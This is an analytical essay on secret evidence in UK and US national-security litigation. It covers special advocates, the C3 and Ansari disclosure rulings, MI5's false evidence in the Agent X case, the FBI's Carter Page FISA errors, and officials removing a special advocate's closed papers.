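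C3 is a British woman in a camp in north-east Syria with three of her children. The government says she travelled to Syria to align herself with Islamic State. The camp authorities will not let the family leave without an official request from the Foreign Office. The Foreign Secretary decided to help in August 2024, changed his mind in April 2025 on national security grounds and confirmed the refusal that July. C3 challenged the refusal and asked for the *AF (No 3)* level of disclosure.

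Jay (2026), in *C3 v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, refused to order more disclosure because he had no power to do so where the right to a fair trial in Article 6 did not apply. In his view, European case law leaves certain core powers of the state outside Article 6, including deportation and tax, and helping a citizen abroad belongs with them. The effect on the family could not change this, because the test looks at the nature of the decision. He said that the consequences for them were immense and that one "could not imagine a case further away from *Tariq*". He also thought that C3's special advocates were doing an excellent job but were "hampered by the absence of instructions" from her. If Article 6 had applied, he would have ordered more disclosure, which is the remedy designed for this situation.

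The *Ansari* case concerned a much shorter intrusion. Fahad Ansari is a solicitor who represents Hamas in its challenge to its UK ban. In August 2025 police stopped him at Holyhead port as he was returning from a family holiday, under a counter-terrorism power that requires no suspicion. They seized his phone and copied its contents, including confidential material about his clients. He sued, and the police relied on closed material. Ansari boycotted large parts of an earlier hearing because he could not trust a system that kept the allegations from him, according to Computer Weekly's *Hamas lawyer seeks appeal following police's seizure of his phone*.

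This time the parties assumed that Article 6 applied, but Chamberlain held in March 2026 that Ansari had no right to *AF (No 3)* disclosure. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan 2026) explains that Chamberlain compared the seizure to a search under a warrant. The police were not exercising the power on the basis of an allegation against Ansari, and the search did not change his legal position. If it led to a prosecution, he would have the usual protections of a criminal trial.

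Chamberlain also rejected a compromise suggested in some earlier judgments, which would give people with fairly serious cases less than the *AF (No 3)* minimum but more than the 2013 Act otherwise would. He thought the standard either applies or does not. The minimum is what a person needs to mount an effective challenge, so disclosing anything less would damage national security without making the hearing fair. He did not think courts were equipped to decide how much damage to national security would be acceptable in each kind of case. A person outside the standard can still receive any gist that would not damage national security.

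A partial gist can be useful, since someone who faces three secret allegations and learns of one can at least answer that one. But a judge would still have to decide how much harm to national security that answer justified, and Chamberlain's doubts about whether courts can do this are hard to dismiss.

He also refused to lower the standard merely because the events were over. Otherwise, as Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* explains, the government could reduce what it had to disclose by releasing a detainee before disclosure fell due. This would matter to anyone suing over an arrest that had already ended.

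The campaign group CAGE objects that the ruling rewards disobedience. Someone who refuses to give the police a password can be prosecuted and then receives full disclosure, whereas someone who complies and later sues may not even get a gist (*Fahad Ansari Goes to Court of Appeal*, 2026). A criminal defendant's risk of conviction explains much of the difference, but the contrast is still uncomfortable.

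Chamberlain refused permission to appeal in April 2026, and Ansari went to the Court of Appeal. On 5 May it halted his claim while it considered the disclosure question, according to Computer Weekly's *Police wrongly identified solicitor Fahad Ansari as Hamas member* (2026). The court does not appear to have published a decision, so the ruling that there is no middle standard remains open to challenge.

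| Case | What was at stake | Right to a gist even if it damages national security |
|---|---|---|
| *A v United Kingdom* (2009) | Detention without charge | Yes |
| *AF (No 3)* (2009) | Curfews and other restrictions on a suspect | Yes |
| *Tariq* (2011) | Compensation for alleged discrimination at work | No |
| *C3* (2026) | Help to leave a camp in Syria | No, because Article 6 does not apply |
| *Ansari* (2026) | The search of a solicitor's phone | No, subject to appeal |

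### Canada's special advocates

Canada uses special advocates mainly when ministers try to remove a non-citizen as a security risk under the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. Parliament added them in 2008, after the Supreme Court of Canada struck down an earlier procedure in which only the judge tested the secret evidence. The advocates can challenge the secrecy of the evidence, question witnesses and, with the judge's permission, use any other power they need to protect the person's interests.

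Canadian special advocates need the judge's permission to communicate about the case once they have read the secret material. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to grant this permission generously. A judge should refuse only if the minister shows a real rather than speculative risk that the conversation would reveal something harmful. The court also held that the person the case is against must always receive enough information to give meaningful instructions. If the minister cannot safely disclose that much, the minister must withdraw the evidence at issue.

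The Canadian advocate therefore has a better chance of hearing about the hospital visit, and the person does not have to argue over whether the case is serious enough for a minimum gist. But the Canadian system also makes it more likely that secrets will be disclosed by accident and that the government will have to abandon a case it believes in. If the only useful question would identify the informer, a Canadian judge will probably refuse it too.

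### Counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence agencies, uses its own lawyer, called counsel to the Tribunal. Counsel assists the judges, who can ask them to argue on behalf of a party excluded from the hearing.

A dispute about Apple shows how flexible the arrangement can be. Apple and a group of campaign organisations brought separate claims over the government's power to order companies to keep the ability to hand over users' data in decrypted form. The Home Office would not confirm or deny that it had given Apple such an order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the case, describe a hearing in three parts. Everyone attended the public part, the campaigners were excluded from the private part, and both Apple and the campaigners were excluded from the closed part.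 Jason Beer, counsel to the Tribunal, argued in support of those excluded.

TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* reports that in November 2026 the Tribunal decided the Home Office must confirm the order but need not reveal every detail. It is hard to know how much Beer contributed, because the claimants' own barristers had already argued in public that the secret was out. They could point to press reports and a social media post by the American director of national intelligence that had more than three million views.

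One lawyer can cover several excluded parties with different levels of access, and the judges can direct that lawyer to the issues that concern them. But each excluded party loses an advocate who represents only its interests, and usually the chance to choose that advocate. Sharing a lawyer was fairly harmless in the Apple case because both claimants wanted the order made public. Sharing would be harder if one excluded party's best argument was that the other was to blame.

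## When the secret file is false or incomplete

All these lawyers work from a file that the agency compiles by searching its own records and deciding what is relevant. A special advocate can complain that the search was too narrow, as al-Libi's advocates did, but neither the advocate nor the judge can search MI5's records themselves. Both depend on the honesty and competence of an organisation that usually wants to win the case.

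The law's main protection is the duty of candour, which requires a public body to give the court the whole relevant truth, including whatever harms its own case. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, explained that an agency that wants to neither confirm nor deny (NCND) a fact must tell the judge, in closed session if necessary, about any occasion on which it has already revealed that fact. If it isn't sure whether it has done so, it must hand over anything that suggests it has. They wrote this after MI5 had admitted giving false evidence about whether it had revealed such a fact.

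The duty falls on the organisation, but typically one officer knows what happened, a colleague writes it up, a third person signs the witness statement and lawyers present it. If the first officer withholds something, the others may pass on a falsehood in good faith.

### Agent X

In June 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a neo-Nazi known in court as X. The BBC later alleged that X had abused two partners and used his work for MI5 to terrorise one of them, "Beth". MI5's head of communications, known as Officer 2, rang De Simone and told him that X was an MI5 informer, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a story. This departed from the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND). De Simone took notes and recorded some of the calls.

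When the BBC planned to name X, the Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction to prevent it. Witness A, an MI5 deputy director who had not taken part in the calls, gave the evidence about them. In January 2022 he stated that MI5 had "neither confirmed nor denied" that X was an informer. De Simone replied that this account did not match his recollection "in various respects", but did not say which.

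Carr and colleagues report that on 13 February the BBC's special advocates, Zubair Ahmad and Dominic Lewis, asked for MI5's notes of the calls. They asked because, if MI5 had already told the BBC about X, it had little reason to hide the same fact from the BBC in court. The government answered that there were no notes. It said MI5 had evidently kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND), because MI5 would have recorded any departure from it and the BBC had not claimed that there was one.

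This was poor reasoning. A missing record is evidence that nothing happened only if the agency normally keeps records, and MI5 had just said that it kept none of these conversations. The judges thought the lack of records should have made MI5 less confident. De Simone's silence was equally weak evidence. He had already disputed Witness A's account, and he did not know what the advocates were asking in the closed proceedings because they could not discuss it with him.

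The advocates sent 11 more questions on 16 February. They asked whether anyone had ever made notes, what searches MI5 had done, whether Witness A had made the calls himself and how sure he was. After a hearing the same day, Chamberlain allowed a closed material procedure, partly because of MI5's evidence that it had kept to NCND. The answers arrived on 24 February, five days before the main hearing, and they added new falsehoods:

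- The government said that MI5 had made no notes or other records. Officer 2 later told investigators that he "almost certainly" had made notes but no longer had them.
- It said that MI5 had no policy of noting all calls with journalists. In fact, MI5's media policy told staff to write up every contact and file the result.
- It referred to a single "June 2020 meeting", although De Simone's evidence later showed nine calls, some of them lasting 40 minutes or more.

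The government also refused to provide a statement from the officer who had spoken to De Simone, saying that one was neither necessary nor proportionate. The advocates had found the right issue within days and asked very good questions, but they faced a flat denial and had almost no time to challenge it.

MI5 then relied on the false account in other proceedings. Beth sued MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In June 2024 the tribunal allowed MI5 to keep to NCND in her case and remarked on the "extensive lengths" to which MI5 had gone to uphold the policy. MI5 used the account again when she challenged that ruling in the High Court.

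The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the agencies' use of surveillance and informers, came closer to the truth. In August 2022 its inspectors found a record authorising Officer 2 to reveal X's role if he thought it necessary. Their draft report concluded that he had done so, and the Commissioner still held that view in December 2023. MI5 denied it, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report of March 2024. *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* says that IPCO responded to the lack of contemporaneous evidence by strengthening its criticism of MI5's record-keeping. That criticism was fair, but the poor records had helped MI5 persuade IPCO to drop a correct finding.

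In November 2024 De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report the truth about the calls. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole account. In December MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to a recording. Within a week, almost three years after the false statement was made, the government warned the judge that its evidence might be wrong.

### What the High Court wanted from agency evidence

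MI5 began an internal disciplinary investigation, and Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's chief lawyer, carried out an external review. Both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court and that Officer 2 had misremembered. Neither MI5 nor Jones had asked De Simone what was said on the calls, although he was the only other person on most of them. He later produced records showing that Officer 2 had also discussed whether five other people worked for MI5, which makes it hard to believe that Officer 2 had just forgotten.

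The special advocates asked for the closed version of the Jones report. The government resisted, saying that the open version was "fair and accurate", and gave way only when Chamberlain indicated that he would probably order disclosure. The open version turned out to have omitted IPCO's investigation. In their July 2025 judgment, Carr and colleagues found both inquiries procedurally deficient and rejected their conclusions. They asked for a new, independent investigation before deciding whether anyone should face proceedings for contempt of court, and they praised the special advocates for helping to bring out the facts.

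They also gave guidance on "corporate" witness statements, in which one person speaks for a whole organisation. If possible, the person with the most direct knowledge should give the evidence. Otherwise, the statement should:

1. Identify the people who supplied the information, in closed evidence if necessary, and say when they gave it.
2. Say whether it comes from documents or from memory, and how confident those people are.
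3. Record that they have read the relevant passage and confirmed it.
4. Explain whether anyone has independently tested what they said.

A statement in this form would have shown in January 2022 that MI5's categorical claim depended on one man's memory of some phone calls. It would not have stopped Officer 2 from lying, but the judge would have known how little evidence supported him.

### The Goldring report

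The new investigation went to Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner. IPCO had experienced inspectors and security-cleared staff, but it was an awkward choice in one respect, because MI5 had misled it too and the case involved a finding that IPCO had itself abandoned. The Prime Minister first had to extend the Commissioner's legal powers, according to IPCO's progress letter, *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2025). In December 2025 IPCO reported that Goldring's team had sought and reviewed "a great many documents" that the courts had not received.

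Goldring's findings, published in July 2026, were much harsher than those of the earlier inquiries. According to IPCO's summary, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), Officer 2 had known throughout that he had departed from NCND, and he had no proper authorisation to do so. Others in MI5 also knew, and X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the people whose information went into the witness statements, because they assumed everyone already understood it.

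IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?* reports that Goldring found Officer 2 had "repeatedly told lies" and his successor, Officer 3, had misled colleagues. Officer 3 accepted in an email that misleading the court could amount to perjury, yet he "effectively shut down" the team that handled X when they tried to point out the truth. According to BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*, De Simone's own account, one of them had told Officer 3, "We have already named him pal". Officer 3 answered that he could "categorically" say they had not.

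MI5 accepted the findings. One officer resigned and MI5 suspended another, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's domestic spy agency admits giving courts evidence based on ‘lies’*. MI5 also settled Beth's claim for an undisclosed sum. Its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, has started what IPCO calls a major change programme, which IPCO will monitor. The Home Secretary promised to strengthen her own oversight, according to LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'*. It is too early to know whether MI5's evidence to courts has become more reliable. There is better evidence for earlier reforms to how MI5 handles informers, which IPCO demanded after its 2022 inspection and has tested since.

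### Why nobody faced contempt proceedings

Anyone who gives a court a false statement without honestly believing it is true can be held in contempt and imprisoned for up to two years. LBC's *Britain's top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* reports that Beth's barrister, Charlotte Kilroy, argued that the dishonesty was "sustained and long-lasting" and that MI5 had benefited from it. She wanted proceedings against current or former officers and against McCallum as head of the service. MI5's barrister, Tim Otty, pointed to its apology and reforms and to the damage already done to Officer 2's reputation.

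On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any individual officer would not be in the public interest. Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026) reports that the judges left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green criticises several of the court's reasons. The judges said that a fine would take resources away from fighting terrorism, but courts fine water companies and charities that also have better uses for the money. They said it was unclear whom to hold in contempt because MI5 appears to have no corporate legal identity. Green replies that the director general could stand in for the service, much as chief constables do for their forces. The judges also thought that the court was not well placed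 to test the evidence, which is odd because testing evidence is a normal part of a court's work.

Green accepts that another reason is stronger. The court could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, some of which were still disputed, so it would have had to establish the facts again, possibly in a long trial with much of it in secret. Still, the decision weakens the duty of candour, because no court imposed a penalty even though MI5 had misled two courts in three sets of proceedings and an official investigation had found lies. Green doubts that prosecutors will act now that judges have said contempt proceedings would not serve the public interest, although prosecutors would have to make their own decision.

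### Carter Page

The FISA Court depends even more on the government's candour, because it usually hears from no one else. Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor him as a suspected agent of Russia, and the court renewed it three times in 2017. Each time, a judge had to find probable cause based on an application that Page could not see.

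In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. Seven were in the first one. Several concerned facts that the FBI knew and that pointed towards Page's innocence:

- Page had been an approved "operational contact" of the CIA between 2008 and 2013 and had told it about meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The CIA had informed the FBI of this relationship in August 2016, but the application used one of Page's Russian contacts against him without mentioning it.
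- Page had told an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman. The application left this out while alleging that Page had acted as Manafort's go-between with Russia.
- The application relied heavily on Christopher Steele, a former MI6 officer whom political opponents of Trump were indirectly paying for research. It overstated how far earlier evidence had confirmed his reliability.

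In January 2017 FBI staff interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted important parts of Steele's reports and described some of the material as rumour. In the last two renewal applications, the FBI told the court that the source had been "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention the contradictions. A judge would reasonably have taken that description as support for Steele.

By then Page was telling journalists that he had helped American intelligence. An FBI supervisor asked whether this was true before swearing to the final application. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the CIA to say that Page was "not a source", and forwarded it to the supervisor. The special advocates in the X case had also asked the right question and received a false answer. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received probation.

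Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias caused the FBI to seek the surveillance. He also found no proof that the case agents intended to mislead the court, but he received no satisfactory explanations for their mistakes. Three separate teams made serious errors in an investigation that the FBI's leaders were watching closely, so inexperience or neglect would not explain them well.

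The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient legal basis. The FISA Court demanded a plan for preventing further errors, and in March 2020 it barred staff under disciplinary or criminal review over the Page applications from working on new ones. The FBI announced more than 40 corrective measures, including new forms, training and a checklist for information about informants. The department later began reviews to look for missing facts and created an internal audit office at the FBI. The case also renewed calls to give the court's amici a larger role.

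Horowitz then examined a wider sample of 29 applications to monitor Americans, filed between 2014 and 2019. The FBI's "Woods Procedures" require agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. The FBI could not find the file for four of the 29. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application. In the final audit in 2021, they counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures in the 29 applications. They also reported that the file was missing or incomplete for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications.

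Most of these errors were small, such as a wrong date or a missing document. The Justice Department counted 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. This is only partly reassuring, because the audit compared each application with its supporting file and did not search the rest of the FBI's records for facts helpful to the target that the agents had left out. It therefore could not have found the most serious problem in the Page case.

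### How the two failures came to light

The ordinary court process did not expose either failure. In the X case, the excluded party happened to be a national broadcaster with lawyers, and its journalist had recorded the phone calls. If Officer 2 had made the same admission to Beth in an unrecorded conversation, it would probably have been her word against MI5's. The special advocates and IPCO's inspectors had suspected the truth but could not prove it.

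Page's case came to light through politics. Newspapers reported the surveillance in 2017, members of Congress fought over it, and the government published redacted applications, which was highly unusual. Horowitz's staff then examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. Normally, if the FISA Court wrongly allowed the FBI to monitor someone, that person would never find out, and no inspector general would spend nearly two years on the case.

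Two scandals are a poor basis for estimating how often secret evidence is false, since scandals are rarely typical. But the lack of other known cases is not very reassuring, because discovering these two took so much luck.

### What a reader can find in the file

An examiner can see some errors in the papers they receive, such as two reports that give different dates or a confident statement that has no source. Ahmad and Lewis found this sort of weakness when they asked how Witness A could be so certain without notes. Other errors leave the papers looking consistent, because the agency has withheld a document or never had the relevant fact.

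| False or misleading account | Where the contrary information was | What an examiner would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 had no policy of noting all calls with journalists | MI5's media policy | A copy of the policy |
| MI5 had not told the BBC that X was an informer | MI5's internal records and De Simone's recordings | X's full file, or a conversation with De Simone |
| Page's contacts with Russian intelligence looked suspicious | The CIA's memo to the FBI | The FBI's case records |
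| Steele's reports accurately reflected what his source had told him | The source's memory | An interview with the source |

Wider access to the agency's records would have helped with the first three. According to the BBC, a decision log in X's file recorded a plan to "reveal the MI5 link to X" and Officer 2's subsequent approach to the BBC. Emails and notes of meetings with X also fitted De Simone's account. A special advocate who could search the file would have had a much stronger reply to MI5's denial.

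Searching in October 2016 could not have produced the interview with Steele's source, because it had not happened yet and someone had to go and question him. Searching would also miss the sale of the phone in the colonel's case if no agency recorded it. In that case, only someone outside the agencies, such as the seller's family or the buyer, is likely to know about the sale.

### Whether better internal checks would be enough

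An agency could reasonably answer that it should fix its own files. Its staff know where the records are, can read them without a dispute over access, and can often correct a mistake in an afternoon. In the X case, members of the handling team already knew the truth. If MI5 had followed its rule about writing up calls, or if its lawyers had spoken to the handling team, the false statement might never have reached a judge.

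But MI5 did have that rule, and the FBI had the Woods Procedures, which it adopted in 2001 after the Justice Department told the FISA Court about errors in some 75 earlier applications. The procedures were a sensible way to catch unsupported statements, but an agent could satisfy them by filing a document that showed what an informer had said, even if the informer was wrong. They also did little to catch omissions, because a fact missing from the application needed no supporting document.

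Internal checkers can also repeat each other's mistakes. MI5 relied on its earlier false answers to the special advocates when it assured IPCO, also falsely, that it had kept to NCND. Its disciplinary investigators accepted Officer 2's story and thanked the people they interviewed for their honesty. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International said in KIOS's *U.K. High Court slams MI5 over informant deception and lack of transparency* (2025) that British oversight places "a huge amount of trust" in MI5 to report its own errors.

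Outside reviewers are not automatically better than inside ones. IPCO was independent and had found the crucial authorisation, but it still gave up the right conclusion when MI5 contradicted it. Horowitz worked for the same department as the FBI and found what four judges had missed. His independence from the FBI's chain of command, his access to its underlying records and his time to interview the people involved mattered more than which department employed him.

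Good internal checks would probably catch most wrong dates and missing documents, and agencies should have them. They are much weaker when a senior officer is lying or when nobody in the agency knows the missing fact. MI5's investigators could have rung De Simone at the start, but they completed their report without doing so and had to reopen it when he sent the court his evidence.

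## Who appoints, houses and supports special advocates

Special advocates do not work for the agency whose evidence they test, but they depend on the government in nearly every other way. A government law officer appoints them, government officials vet them, and the department that employs their support staff also employs the lawyers on the other side. To ask an agency awkward questions, advocates need a secure room and a lot of help with the papers, and they must not lose their clearance for asking.

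### Appointment, vetting and pay

A minister who decides to apply for a closed material procedure under the 2013 Act must immediately tell the Attorney General, who can appoint a special advocate from a panel of security-cleared barristers. The Advocate General does the same in Northern Ireland. Without an advocate, the minister cannot rely on closed material at any hearing that the other side knows about.

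The Attorney General is also the government's chief legal adviser. In 2001 Britain began to detain foreign terrorist suspects without charge. In his June 2026 judgment in al-Libi's case, Chamberlain recalls that some detainees refused to deal with their advocates because the law officers who chose the advocates also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended letting the excluded party nominate someone from a list of cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and excluded parties have almost always nominated their advocates since. Al-Libi, for example, nominated Tim Buley and Rachel Toney.

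The nominee must then pass a "taint check", in which officials look at whether the advocate learned anything in earlier closed cases that he or she might accidentally reveal when meeting the excluded party. The risk is real, but the check can count experience against an advocate. Toney was useful to al-Libi because she had read Abu Zubaydah's files, and that sort of knowledge is what officials screen for. If the body that controls the intelligence is also the excluded party's opponent, the check gives it some influence over who argues against it.

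Ouseley thought the check reasonable but not necessary for every appointment. He wanted the law officers to take charge of it, with brief reasons for any objection and a quick review. In its 2024 reply, the UK government insisted on checking every nominee, even a newcomer who has never seen a closed file, because unspecified "other factors" might rule that person out.

In its evidence to Ouseley, the government had also suggested that open representatives should stop helping to choose the advocate, saying the practice "should be discouraged". The government kept its submission confidential, but the suggestion became public when UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) published the special advocates' response. Excluded parties have kept the right to nominate, but it rests on practice and the government could try again to restrict it.

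Advocates need Developed Vetting, the clearance that gives regular access to top secret material. They are self-employed barristers, and the state pays them for this work at rates it set in 2001. Those rates had not changed by May 2024, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), so inflation had greatly reduced their real value.

### The Support Office

The Commons committee had also heard that special advocates needed more help. The government responded in 2006 by creating the Special Advocates' Support Office inside the Government Legal Department (GLD), whose lawyers represent ministers and the intelligence agencies in court. GLD employs the office's staff, although they are expected to act independently of it. One team prepares and delivers closed material, and another deals with the excluded party and the open representative. The office handles the advocate's requests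 to communicate with either of them.

Kashif Tariq's lawyers argued in 2011 that this arrangement was unfair, partly because the Support Office shared premises with GLD. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Mance thought the office was in practice a separate unit behind an effective "Chinese wall", and that any gap that an advocate or judge suspected "would at once be brought to light".

Barristers share offices called chambers. If the building is secure enough, an advocate can usually keep closed papers there in a safe, along with a secure computer for notes and drafts. Support Office staff deliver and collect the papers, and chambers staff let them in. This saves the advocate from travelling to a government building to read every document.

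Northern Ireland had no such system when Ouseley reported to the Ministry of Justice. Advocates there made appointments to read closed material on official premises, sometimes well outside Belfast. The Northern Ireland Office, the police and the Ministry of Defence provided the rooms, so an advocate might have to ask the opposing party for a room to prepare in.

### What the advocates complained about

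While Parliament was debating the 2013 Act, the government promised special advocates better support, further training and a searchable database of closed judgments. Thirty-three special advocates, who between them had experience of every case under the Act, told Ouseley in June 2021 that the government had broken these promises and made closed procedures more unfair than necessary. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that they waited 16 days for permission to publish their submission and received it six days before the deadline for evidence. Officials had also objected to special advocates joining wider public discussion of closed procedures, although special advocates had long given evidence to Parliament in public.

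By October 2015 the Support Office was so short of staff that advocates thought the shortage was affecting their professional standards. Support improved in 2016, worsened at the end of 2017 and recovered after June 2018. The Office struggled partly because many potential recruits did not want to go through Developed Vetting. Training had almost stopped in the Act's first five years, so new advocates learned on the job.

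Officials built the database in 2012 and agreed rules for using it by mid-2013, but the government told Ouseley that it did not know what had happened after that. The courts later set up a library of closed judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice in London. It held paper copies in an area reserved for judges, and nobody could search them electronically. By the time Ouseley inspected the library, no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it.

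An earlier closed judgment might show that a court had released a gist about a similar kind of source. Special advocates complained that government lawyers could cite such judgments, while they could do so only if they happened to know of them. Ouseley was not persuaded that this had made a real difference, because neither side had a searchable database and few of the judgments contained points of general use. He may be right about the size of the effect, but GLD acts in many of these cases and can search its own files or ask a colleague, which is harder for a barrister who sees only a few.

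He accepted most of the other complaints about resources. He recommended that the law officers, GLD and the Support Office urgently work out what advocates needed, and that the Ministry of Justice make sure they got it, with a budget. He thought Northern Ireland's needs were the most pressing. He also wanted a new database quickly, and annual reports listing the remaining problems.

### The refusal of new appointments

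Angus McCullough announced in October 2023 that he would accept no new appointments as a special advocate. Ouseley's report had been public for almost a year, and the government had not replied to it. McCullough had been a special advocate for more than 20 years and believed he was the longest-serving. He wrote on the UK Human Rights Blog that nobody could remove the basic unfairness of secret hearings, but that the government was adding to it by neglecting the advocates who were supposed to reduce it. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would not take new cases either. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

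A special advocate has no veto in any single case. But the government needs an advocate before it can use closed material, so a large enough group could halt the whole system by refusing work. Refusing work is a clumsy way to get a database or a room in Belfast, because excluded parties lose access to the most experienced advocates while the refusal lasts.

The government replied to Ouseley on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved, as the Law Gazette noted. It said it had begun looking for a Support Office site in Northern Ireland and was discussing what more training would require. It also promised two databases, one with summaries of closed judgments and one with the full text, which was more than Ouseley had asked for. However, it expected advocates to use them at the Support Office, whereas Ouseley had wanted the summaries on secure devices where advocates worked. The government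 gave no budget or completion date. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) expressed "profound disappointment" at the reply.

Closed procedures continued despite the refusals. Courts went on making declarations under the Act, so enough advocates must have been willing to serve. It is unclear how far the government has got with the Belfast office, the training and the databases.

### The papers in Rachel Toney's safe

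Abu Zubaydah's claim ended in a settlement in July 2025. That month, Toney asked the Support Office to take away some of his closed files because they were filling her safe. MI6 requested their return in August and Toney asked again in November, but nobody came to collect them.

She openly drew on the remaining files in al-Libi's case, in meetings with the government's barristers and at a closed hearing on 26 November. The barristers also referred to the earlier disclosure, and nobody objected. Six days after the hearing, an MI6 caseworker emailed GLD to say that one of the advocates was working on another case and "should not have access to that material". On 16 December Chamberlain ruled in Toney's favour.

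On 14 January 2026 the Support Office told Toney that the government's legal team wanted the files that day. She asked to keep them until the next hearing, on 23 February, and said she might have to raise the matter with the judge if the agencies disagreed. An MI6 lawyer replied on 19 January that the service's trust in her "has been dented" and that MI6 was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. The next day an MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General as well, since special advocates are appointed at the Attorney's discretion.

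At 2.08 that afternoon, a GLD security officer emailed Toney to say he would collect the papers the same day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out and did not agree to anyone removing notes she or other advocates had written. She asked him to come later in the week. He had already set off and could not read his work email on his phone.

Some time after three o'clock, a GLD security officer, someone from the Support Office and a member of the GLD team that represents the agencies arrived at Toney's chambers. Chambers staff gave them access to the safe. They took the Abu Zubaydah files and deleted his folder from her secure laptop. They also took out papers from her separate work as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the same agencies, but put them back after realising what the papers were.

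Three days later GLD let Toney look at her papers, but only with its security officers in the room. Before she arrived, one of the officers had told colleagues that she could have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to hand over the material. On 6 February Chamberlain ordered the government, with its consent, to return everything to her safe. The head of GLD later apologised to Toney for "a collective failure".

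The International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute condemned the UK search of a barrister's chambers as a threat to fair trials. It said the seizure gave the government an unfair advantage in a case about complicity in torture, according to Davis Vanguard's *IBA Human Rights Institute Condemns UK Search of Barrister’s Chambers* (2026).

### What the judge found

The government told Chamberlain that Toney's plan to use the papers in a second case had raised national security concerns. It also said that the visitors had not seen her refusal, that chambers staff had let them in, and that they had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags without reading them. He accepted that the visit was not unlawful and that no lawyer for the agencies had read the papers. He still criticised the officials involved on five grounds:

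1. MI5, MI6 and, to a lesser extent, GLD thought Toney had behaved improperly. There had never been any basis for this, and the government's barrister disowned the criticism only when Chamberlain questioned him about it in March.
2. GLD's security staff believed that they owned whatever special advocates wrote about closed material and could take it back "at any time".
3. The visit blurred the line between the Support Office and the rest of GLD. There was no need to rush it or to carry it out in Toney's absence, and only Support Office staff should have gone. The office should have resisted the agencies' demands much more strongly.
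4. Officials gave too little thought to confidential material, such as an advocate's notes and messages from the excluded party's own lawyers.
5. They gave no thought at all to the papers from other cases that advocates keep in the same safe.

Al-Libi's lawyers and the special advocates had made the more serious allegation that the agencies wanted to stop Toney from using documents that were helping her win, according to *High Court in Guantanamo detainee’s torture claim* (2026) by his solicitors, Bhatt Murphy. Chamberlain declined to find an improper purpose. MI6 had first asked for the papers before it was clear that she was using them, and its officers thought she was not allowed to. He also accepted closed evidence that there were general national security reasons to object to her using them. But he found that the officers' urgency in December and January "flowed directly from her use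 of that material".

His conclusion about motive is reasonable on those facts, but not very reassuring. The officers seem to have sincerely regarded an opponent's effective work as a security problem, so a rule against bad faith would not have kept them out of her safe.

They were also partly right about the law, because Chamberlain ruled that advocates need permission to reuse closed documents. He accepted that the written rule covers only a "party" to a case, which an advocate is not, but thought it would be unprincipled to exempt advocates. He did not have to decide the point, because the government had by then agreed to let Toney use the papers as long as they stayed somewhere within government. He added that he would certainly have given her permission if anyone had objected at the earlier hearings.

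GLD has begun a "lessons learned" exercise to write guidance on storing and collecting classified papers. It planned to give its senior staff a draft within 21 days of the June judgment, and then to give advocates, courts and government bodies, including the intelligence agencies, 28 days to comment. On that timetable the consultation could have ended in August 2026, but it is unclear whether GLD has issued the guidance. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* notes that the court put off deciding whether to take further action until the exercise is complete.

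### What independence would require

Letting the excluded party nominate an advocate dealt with much of the early distrust, but the Attorney General still has discretion over the appointment. The MI5 lawyer who thought of writing to the Attorney evidently saw that discretion as a way to put pressure on an advocate. A judge could make the appointments instead, as the FISA Court's judges do with their amici. Any system for testing the evidence behind a strike would likewise need to prevent the unit that wants the strike from choosing who checks the evidence.

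Funding for advocates also needs to be kept at a distance from the agencies. Support for advocates got worse and better several times without any change in the law, apparently depending on how much attention GLD was paying. Ouseley's idea of making the Ministry of Justice responsible would keep the budget within government but move it away from the department that represents the agencies.

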